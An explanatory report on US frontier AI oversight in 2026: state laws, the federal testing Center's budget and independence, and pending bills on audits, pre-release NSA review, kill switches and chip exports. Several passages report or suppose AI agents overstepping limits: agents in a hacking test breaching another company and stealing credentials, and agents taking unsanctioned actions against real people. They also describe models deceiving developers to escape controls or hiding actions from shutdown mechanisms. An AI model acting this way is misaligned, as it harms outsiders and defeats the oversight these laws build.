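California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to have a safety framework and to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report certain serious incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law therefore covers internal use, which Executive Order 14409 leaves out, but developers do not need the state's approval to train or release a model.

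California said the breach fell below the law's threshold for a reportable incident, according to Mission Local. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The theft of credentials at one company is far below that level of harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but it exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test qualifies for that exemption.

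The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) concludes in a commentary that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach under any of the state AI laws, and that a mandatory report would have contained very little anyway. OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI regulator, as LawAI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the act with California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish and implement safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

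The Trump administration has asked Commerce to help get rid of such laws. The December 2025 order on a national AI framework gave the Department 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. The list was to include laws that make developers disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, so California's reporting duties were an obvious candidate. The Justice Department would set up a group of lawyers to sue states, and Commerce, through NTIA, would make states with such laws ineligible for part of the money in a $42 billion federal broadband programme.

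Commerce may lawfully write the list because it doesn't change anyone's rights, and developers would still have to obey any state law on it. Zhang and colleagues note that state AI laws generally remain valid unless Congress overrides them, regardless of the order. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law, but it must base its case on the Constitution or an existing federal statute, not on a president's preference for lighter regulation.

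Attaching conditions to the broadband money puts more pressure on states but is legally more doubtful. The power to attach conditions to federal grants comes from Congress's control of spending, as the Institute for Law & AI explains, although agencies often have considerable discretion in running a programme. Congress created the broadband programme to bring internet connections to places that lack them. NTIA would have to find authority in the programme's statute for a condition about AI safety reports, and a state could argue that it had no notice of such a condition when it accepted the programme.

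The order has not ended California's or New York's law. California's remains in force, and New York's reporting deadline takes effect in January.

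## Why do critics call these agencies underpowered, and what do others reply?

Critics focus mostly on the Center. They say that it has too little money, that officials can ignore its findings, that the White House has too much control over it, and that its parent department exists to promote business. The evidence is strongest for the complaints about money and White House control. Defenders of NIST's present role reply that a testing office learns more from companies, and earns more trust, if it cannot punish anyone. That is a reasonable argument for keeping enforcement out of NIST, but not for leaving the Center so small or so easy to overrule. BIS does have enforcement power, but critics usually complain that it has too few officers for the trade it polices.

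### Money and staff

Congress gives the Center about $10 million a year. MeriTalk reported in 2024 that the Center also received $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology. Transformer describes this award as a loan split across two years, which brings the Center's funding for 2026 to about $15 million. If each employee cost $250,000 in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

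People usually compare the Center with the UK AI Security Institute, which does similar work for the British government. The British science ministry, DSIT, allocated the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year (DSIT, 2025). A later DSIT spending plan gives it £60 million a year until 2029/30.

Published comparisons of the two budgets differ. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the Center's funding, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says the Center gets about one-eighth of its counterpart's budget. Neither shows its working, but both figures are easy to reproduce at an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound:

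| British budget | Center at $10 million | Center at $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025/26) | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026/27) | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |

Transformer probably counted the loan and used the older British figure, and AP probably left out the loan and used the newer one. AP's ratio is the better guide to the future because the loan runs out. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the Center's budget at "roughly one-tenth" of the British one, which is slightly too low.

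The gap in testing capacity may be smaller than these ratios suggest, since the British institute, UK AISI, also funds outside research and reports more than £15 million in grants. Still, Transformer says UK AISI has more than three times the Center's staff, and DSIT says the institute's technical staff alone had grown to over 100 by 2026.

Transformer also points out that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none that the Center found. This suggests that the Center finds fewer vulnerabilities, but companies choose what to publish, and they could not include anything the Center found in classified tests. The Center did find the serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

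The Federation's memo is more specific about what the Center lacks. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and a government office that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The memo says 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for this work, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its models in 2024. But the chips would need a facility that could withstand an attack by a foreign government. Largely for that reason, the memo estimates set-up costs of $155 million to $275 million, and then $67 million to $155 million a year.

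Hardly anyone defends the present budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the Center would benefit from more resources. The strongest defense of the current arrangement is that the Center gets a lot done with few resources. NIST counts more than 40 evaluations, DSIT says the British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and the Federation's memo calls the Center's work consistently rigorous. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the Center can evaluate the same model several times.

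### Influence over decisions

More funding would not require anyone to act on the Center's findings. Transformer reports that the Center was only peripherally involved when the administration blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026 and when it delayed OpenAI's. The Center had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and officials briefed Chris Fall, then the Center's director, on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders.

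Other evidence makes the Center look less marginal. When members of Congress asked who had evaluated the danger, BIS's Jeffrey Kessler pointed to the Center. It also tested GPT-5.6 before the public launch, as well as Anthropic's repaired safeguards. The Center may have supplied evidence for several decisions without having much say in any of them. Its tests in the Anthropic case were favourable, but Transformer says it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to restore access to the company's models.

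Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, blames the lack of a law more than the Center's position. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he calls the current system "wholly inadequate" and says that without legislation the government is left with "ad hoc legal contortions". The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that five Democratic senators made a related complaint in August. They asked the administration to state its policy on limiting access to advanced models, saying the uncertainty was bad for both industry and national security.

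The British institute shows that a testing office can have influence without regulatory power. Some of that influence comes from its leaders' connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so she can report alarming findings to the prime minister directly. In September 2025, the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and British regulators use its findings in their work.

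The institute's relations with developers also matter. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said developers respected the institute and "That is why it has early access". Earning that respect takes skilled staff, who are easier to keep with a budget planned four years ahead. The Center has some excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models, but it cannot promise new recruits much stability.

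The British institute, which American critics admire, still cannot stop a release. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that its analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images (Westminster Brief). Ministers have responded partly with new legal powers over chatbots, but these belong to the government, so the institute still relies on others to compel companies.

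### Independence from the White House

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was the Center's director for four days in April 2026 before the White House asked him to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says some officials attribute his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Removing him for that reason would be hard to reconcile with a neutral testing office, although having a director test his former employer's models also raises an ordinary conflict-of-interest concern.

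His successor, Fall, left in July after three months. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House had reportedly ousted him. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) and AP both report that he resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then took over as the Center's acting head. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier, so he was learning to run the parent agency at the same time. The Center still had no permanent director in early November.

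In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the Center to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times. Some of their colleagues thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing and that the order had given a new group work the Center was already doing. The White House replied that many agencies were contributing and working closely together, which did not explain why the reports had to stop.

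There could be a good security reason to withhold results, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network might help someone repeat the attack. But the Center could leave out those details and still publish how often the model succeeded. Members of both parties objected. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role in testing but asked the White House to let the Center publish as much as possible, partly because its reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

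The Center published some assessments after officials ordered the halt, although AP wrote in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research. One covered GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released after the order. On 23 July the Center released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report on another Chinese model. Khanna complained that the recent assessments omitted results on propaganda and censorship, even though under Trump's AI Action Plan, the Center was supposed to study those subjects and publish its findings where appropriate.

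UK AISI has continued to publish, even when the news is embarrassing. It disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

In October the White House planned to move three of the Center's senior officials closer to the president's staff. According to CNA, they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the Center. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce.

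That arrangement is now less settled. Cairncross is preparing to leave, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director*. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 November that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would run the office until the Senate confirms a successor. If the October plan still stands, the Center's civilian researchers may be reporting partly to the head of the intelligence services.

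Critics quoted by AP fear that officials will soften or hide findings that embarrass a favoured company. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries that treating AI safety as a national security matter brings secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

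Others told AP that being closer to Trump could give the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because in June the Center did the tests while people nearer the president made the decisions. In July 2026 a British minister announced a similar move, saying the AI Security Institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

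The Center's closeness to power is therefore a smaller problem than its lack of a permanent director and its inability to publish its results. With both, outsiders would have a chance of noticing when the White House ignored or altered those results. As things stand, a finding that a favoured company's model is dangerous could reach a White House adviser and go no further.

### Promoting AI and checking it

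Commerce's stated mission is to create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity. Transformer notes that this mission could conflict with the Center's safety work, and that some members of Congress have discussed moving the Center elsewhere.

The Center's documents support this. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy" first among the Center's focus areas. The list also included shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. On its website, NIST says the Center will be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. When Lutnick renamed the Center in 2025, he said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

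The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the agency in 1974, partly because critics doubted that it could do both jobs properly. The Center's conflict is milder because it licenses nothing, but it still chooses what to test and what to say about the results. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both warn the public about Chinese competitors. Confidentiality and security may explain why similar reports on American models have not appeared, but the department's interest in selling American AI could also explain it.

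Others reply that customers will not adopt AI they cannot trust, so security helps the industry grow. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the 2025 reorganisation on those grounds. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes him as saying that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". Carson added that lawmakers still had to give the Center enough resources and authority.

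Commerce has also shown that it is willing to hurt an American developer, which weakens the claim that it always sides with industry. In June it cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its main new product. The conflict is most likely to matter in less dramatic cases, for example if the Center found a moderate flaw in a popular American model while Commerce was trying to persuade foreign governments to buy it.

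### The case for a NIST that cannot punish anyone

In comments to the White House in March 2025, Google proposed roughly this arrangement, with Commerce and NIST leading on voluntary evaluations, guidelines and research into benchmarks, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Anthropic went further in its own comments, saying that developers "should be required to test their systems" if there was evidence of critical risks to national security. OpenAI defended the Center in June 2026 and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. These companies know the Center's work well, but they have an interest in a tester that cannot block their products.

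One argument is that companies tell more to an agency that cannot punish them. When the FAA set up a system for reporting near misses in 1975, for example, American pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which removes the names from reports, took over collecting them the following year, and pilots have since sent in well over a million.

The Center's record fits this argument up to a point. Developers often give it models with weakened safeguards, which they might hesitate to hand to an agency that could fine them for what it found. But developers reveal only what they want to. Drug companies give the FDA far more data because they cannot sell a drug otherwise. While under a Commerce order, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access and more help with research, so pressure may produce more disclosure than trust does.

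The Center may already be losing the advantage of posing no threat to companies. It can pass its findings to BIS unless an agreement forbids it, and Kessler's testimony suggests that BIS relied on those findings when it acted against Anthropic. Companies could come to see the Center as an enforcer even though it can't make them hand over what they withhold.

Another argument is that people trust NIST's standards partly because it doesn't enforce anything. The Federation's memo cites NIST's encryption standards, which companies around the world use voluntarily. But in 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had standardised. NIST told people to stop using it and later withdrew it. Although NIST had no enforcement power then either, its relationship with the NSA put its neutrality in doubt. That is a reason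 to be careful about how closely the Center works with the NSA under Executive Order 14409.

A more technical objection is that nobody yet knows how to test AI well enough to base a licence on the results. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Older methods record a success if an agent books the right flight, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the testing practices that members of an international network founded by the Center agree on, along with the network's open questions.

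The joint report on Kimi K3 shows how awkward a pass mark would be. The testers asked the model to attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Suppose a law banned any model that could finish it, and Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten. A regulator that allowed only three attempts would usually miss the danger:

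0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, or a 73 per cent chance of seeing no success

The simulated network also had no defenders, so a model that completes the attack there might fail against a real company. Regulators in other fields handle this kind of uncertainty by setting a number of trials and a margin for error, but they have had decades to debate those numbers.

This is a good objection to a fixed pass mark, at least for now, but a weak one to letting the government demand access or test results, which evaluators need to improve their methods. The government has also restricted models despite the immature science, as it did in June without publishing a test.

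The last argument is that licensing would protect the largest companies. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that big AI developers wanted regulation to shield them from start-ups and open-source competitors. Sacks has argued more broadly that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever runs it. Delays do hurt small firms more. OpenAI could send technical staff to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6 and keep earning money from its older models, while a start-up with one product and six months of cash might not survive a long review.

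But voluntary testing also favors large companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the government's draft testing framework before officials discussed it with smaller companies. A public licensing rule could at least exempt small developers openly, for instance by covering only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, although that would also exempt small but dangerous biology models.

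## What would new legislation change?

The main proposals before Congress would give the government some of the power that Commerce lacks over domestic developers, but none had become law by early December 2026. One would write the Center into law without giving it enforcement power. Others would let officials delay a release or shut a model down, though two of these rely on the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security rather than on Commerce. The measures closest to passing deal with chip exports.

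| Proposal | Responsible agency | Covered models | Duty | Sanction | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | NIST, through the Center | Systems the Center would define | None; testing stays voluntary | None | House bill, not law |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce, through the Center | Frontier models | Transparency and outside audits | Up to $1 million per violation | Discussion draft from June |
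| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce, through a new under secretary | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Safety framework, audits, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension | House bill; one sponsor reportedly revising it |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce writes rules; NSA reviews models | "Covered foundation models" | Submit model and records before release | Release generally blocked until the developer follows NSA recommendations | House bill, introduced 10 November |
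| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Keep a shutdown capability, report incidents, obey orders | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | House bill, not law |
| Cantwell framework | NIST writes standards | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Testing, audits before release, incident reports | None specified | Published 7 October; not a bill |

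### Putting the Center into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the Center by law for a few years but hardly change its powers. The Secretary of Commerce would have to set it up inside NIST within 60 days and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a proposal dated 22 June, would give the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Developers would still submit their models by voluntary agreement.

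The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice what Congress gives the Center now but about a quarter of the British institute's budget. An authorisation is a ceiling, so Congress could later provide less. The Center could hire up to 15 specialists on salaries as high as the vice president's. The arrangement would expire five years after enactment.

The director would gain a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might have given the Center more say in the June decisions. The director could also publish evaluations. But the Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill does not protect the director from dismissal, so the White House could probably still keep an unwelcome report private.

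Developers would get stronger protection. No federal, state or local government could regulate an activity using information that a developer gave the Center about it. If BIS wanted to base an export order on such information, the developer could object. Lawyers would probably argue over whether the protection covers the Center's own test results as well as the documents and models it received.

The bill also allows but does not require the Secretary to study whether to move the Center to another Commerce agency or make it a separate agency within the Department. The study could recommend new powers and more money. It would not cover moving the Center out of Commerce, the option that matters most to people who think the Department's job of promoting business conflicts with testing.

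The main objection to the bill is that a developer could still refuse a test or ignore the result. Supporters say it would improve security without slowing the industry. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, among the bill's endorsers. Technology companies have an obvious reason to like a bill that protects their information and gives them no new duties.

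Another bill would add to NIST's work without making it a regulator. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. Under the bill, Congress would ask NIST for guidelines on tracking AI agents and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

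### Licensed auditors and an emergency halt

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a much larger role for Commerce. Their draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the Center from fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. That is ten times the Center's present budget and more than the British institute gets. It is also within the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of the cost of running a secure testing facility, though not of building one.

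The Center would still write voluntary guidelines, but it would also license the private auditors who check developers. This would give it direct power over the auditors and some indirect power over the companies that need them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and labour groups.

The draft Great American AI Act would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry groups disliked the draft's auditing system, while a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

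The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, focuses on frontier models. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could write binding rules, after public comment, and license auditors.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting order, but it closes one gap by also counting later training. Suppose the developer in the earlier example stops its main run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations to stay below the threshold. If it then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve the model, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁶ and the bill applies.

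A developer's duties depend on its size over the past three years:

- Any developer of a frontier model would publish a report on the model's abilities and risks when it deploys it.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it had done so.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed auditor to assess whether its safety measures were good enough.

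These size tests are the sponsors' main protection for small companies, but they leave odd gaps. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI and earned only $40 million would not need a safety framework, because the requirement applies only to companies that meet both tests. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a small biology model would stay outside the bill even if it proved dangerous.

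A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Counting only money, a 1 per cent chance of a $200 billion disaster is an expected loss of $2 billion, so a model with $3 billion in expected benefits would pass. Honest auditors could easily disagree about every one of these numbers, and many people would reject the gamble even if the numbers were right.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report serious incidents to the Under Secretary. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general would enforce the act, along with any state attorneys general who chose to take part.

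The bill would also give Commerce the power it most clearly lacks today, which is to stop a domestic training run that involves no export. WLRN reports that the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

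OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this bill, because losing control of a frontier model is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. Officials would have had more trouble justifying a suspension of OpenAI's work, because they would have needed to show a risk of something far worse than the theft of one company's credentials.

The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. That line provides only that the Secretary appoints this official, whereas the head of BIS needs Senate confirmation. An official with this much responsibility but little independence could easily end up in the Center's position, with the White House making the real decisions.

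Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The new version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal one and would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the end of November.

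### One release under the American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, Commerce would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and the NSA would review the models. Such a law would remove the main legal obstacle to compulsory testing, although developers could still raise First Amendment objections.

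Suppose the bill has passed, Commerce has finished its rules, and the Texas developer has a covered model ready to sell. On 1 March the developer gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA then has 30 days, until 31 March, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

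If the NSA finds nothing to correct, the developer can launch. If it finds that the model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, it might recommend a stronger filter, and the developer would generally have to add it before launching. If the testers need more time, they can take another 30 days, until 30 April. The bill allows only one extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

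If the government has not completed the review by then, the developer may release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, which was one of the weaknesses of the hypothetical Commerce rule. But a model could also reach the public before its review is finished because the NSA was short of staff. As the deadline approached, officials might issue a long list of precautionary recommendations rather than let the deadline pass.

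The developer would need another review before deploying a substantially modified version. With four such updates a year, it could spend up to 240 days waiting, though it could work on other things in the meantime. The reviews come before release, so they would do little about a model that escapes during training or testing.

Critics say such reviews would slow the industry. Trump ruled out licensing in Executive Order 14409, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Gottheimer replied that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation" but about deploying AI safely. He also argues that private testers cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and security clearances.

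### Shutdown orders from Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would deal with models already in use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and would have to report any serious incident within 15 days.

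After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to act. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one respect. Officials must first determine that an incident has occurred, so they could not shut down a model merely because a test suggested it might help a terrorist.

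The incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include some events that need not hurt anyone, such as a system concealing its actions from a shutdown mechanism or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

However, the bill excludes incidents during red-teaming or "other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face breach was excluded because its agents were taking a hacking test. The government would have replied that the test stopped being controlled when the agents entered another company's systems. Congress could settle the point by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects outsiders.

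A company that defied an order for a week could owe $140 million, a large sum even for a frontier developer. It would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail, whereas a missed deadline under Gottheimer's bill favours the developer. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, which Anthropic could not easily have done in June.

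Abruptly shutting down a model could do damage if a hospital or power company relied on it. The bill would therefore require officials to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider milder measures, such as slowing the system down or switching customers to an earlier version. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

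### Why sponsors look outside Commerce

Gottheimer's argument about clearances helps explain why his bill relies on the NSA, which already sets the threshold for the voluntary reviews. Homeland Security was probably chosen for shutdown orders because CISA has experience with cyberattacks on infrastructure. Both agencies are much larger than the Center. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, more than 250 times what Congress gives the Center.

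Other sponsors have chosen different agencies. A 2025 bill would put the Department of Energy in charge of compulsory testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secret facilities and supercomputers. A House bill would have the Federal Trade Commission make developers publish information about their training data and algorithms, which fits the agency's role in policing what companies tell consumers.

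Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would keep NIST in a central role. MeriTalk reports that under her 7 October framework, NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would keep testing the systems, and auditors would verify that a developer met the standards before it released a model. Developers would have to give the testers and auditors the access they needed.

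Cantwell's framework would turn NIST's voluntary standards into something close to a condition of release. But she did not name an agency to enforce the standards or set a penalty for breaking them. She says managing the risks takes "clear safety standards, continuous testing, and reporting of serious failures". A bill based on her framework would also need to name a regulator, which could be NIST.

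### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress is much closer to changing the rules on chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who say that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include three measures in the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved the measures.

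The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, but a few days earlier Lau and colleagues described a revised version as permanent. The Act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. If that provision survives, BIS would no longer have to rely entirely on ECRA to defend its November rule on data centres, and the separate Remote Access Security Act would matter less.

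The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* adds that Congress could block licences for countries such as China, much as it reviews arms sales. The final decision would then move from Commerce to Congress, so an administration that wanted to repeat the H200 policy with a better chip would have to persuade legislators first.

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same. A recent change to the bill would let companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China if they get American permission.

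Nvidia and others in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia has announced it will require some overseas customers to use its tracking software. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues more convincingly that the sales bans would give the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market. Supporters reply that American chips have been leaking into China under the present rules, and Huang conceded to a House panel on 1 December that some had.

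None of the three measures has become law, and none would limit what an American developer may train or release at home. The House approved its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate had failed the week before, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. As of 4 December, negotiators expected to release a final text within days.

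The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that Trump needs it to fund the war with Iran. In the same article, an advocate for tighter rules gave at least a couple of chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing, though he spoke before the news of Scott's approval. But in 2025 the White House helped Nvidia get a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

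### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill not enacted by then dies, so sponsors of even popular AI bills will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will then decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cantwell, who led the Senate Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025, is in line to lead it again. Democratic committee chairs will also be able to subpoena Commerce officials about chip licences or the June order against Anthropic. Trahan will need Obernolte less to get a hearing, though she may still want Republican votes.

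Democrats would need Republican votes to pass anything Trump opposed. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With their present numbers, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", which suggests he would resist a compulsory testing law. A new incident could change his mind or the minds of Republicans in Congress.

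Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently, which goes far beyond Trahan's audits. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority over AI.

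Voters may push lawmakers to act. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. A new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, which Moran will help lead, already has more than two dozen members. The elections also gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, so companies that dislike state AI laws may have more reason to accept a federal law in exchange for limits on state ones.
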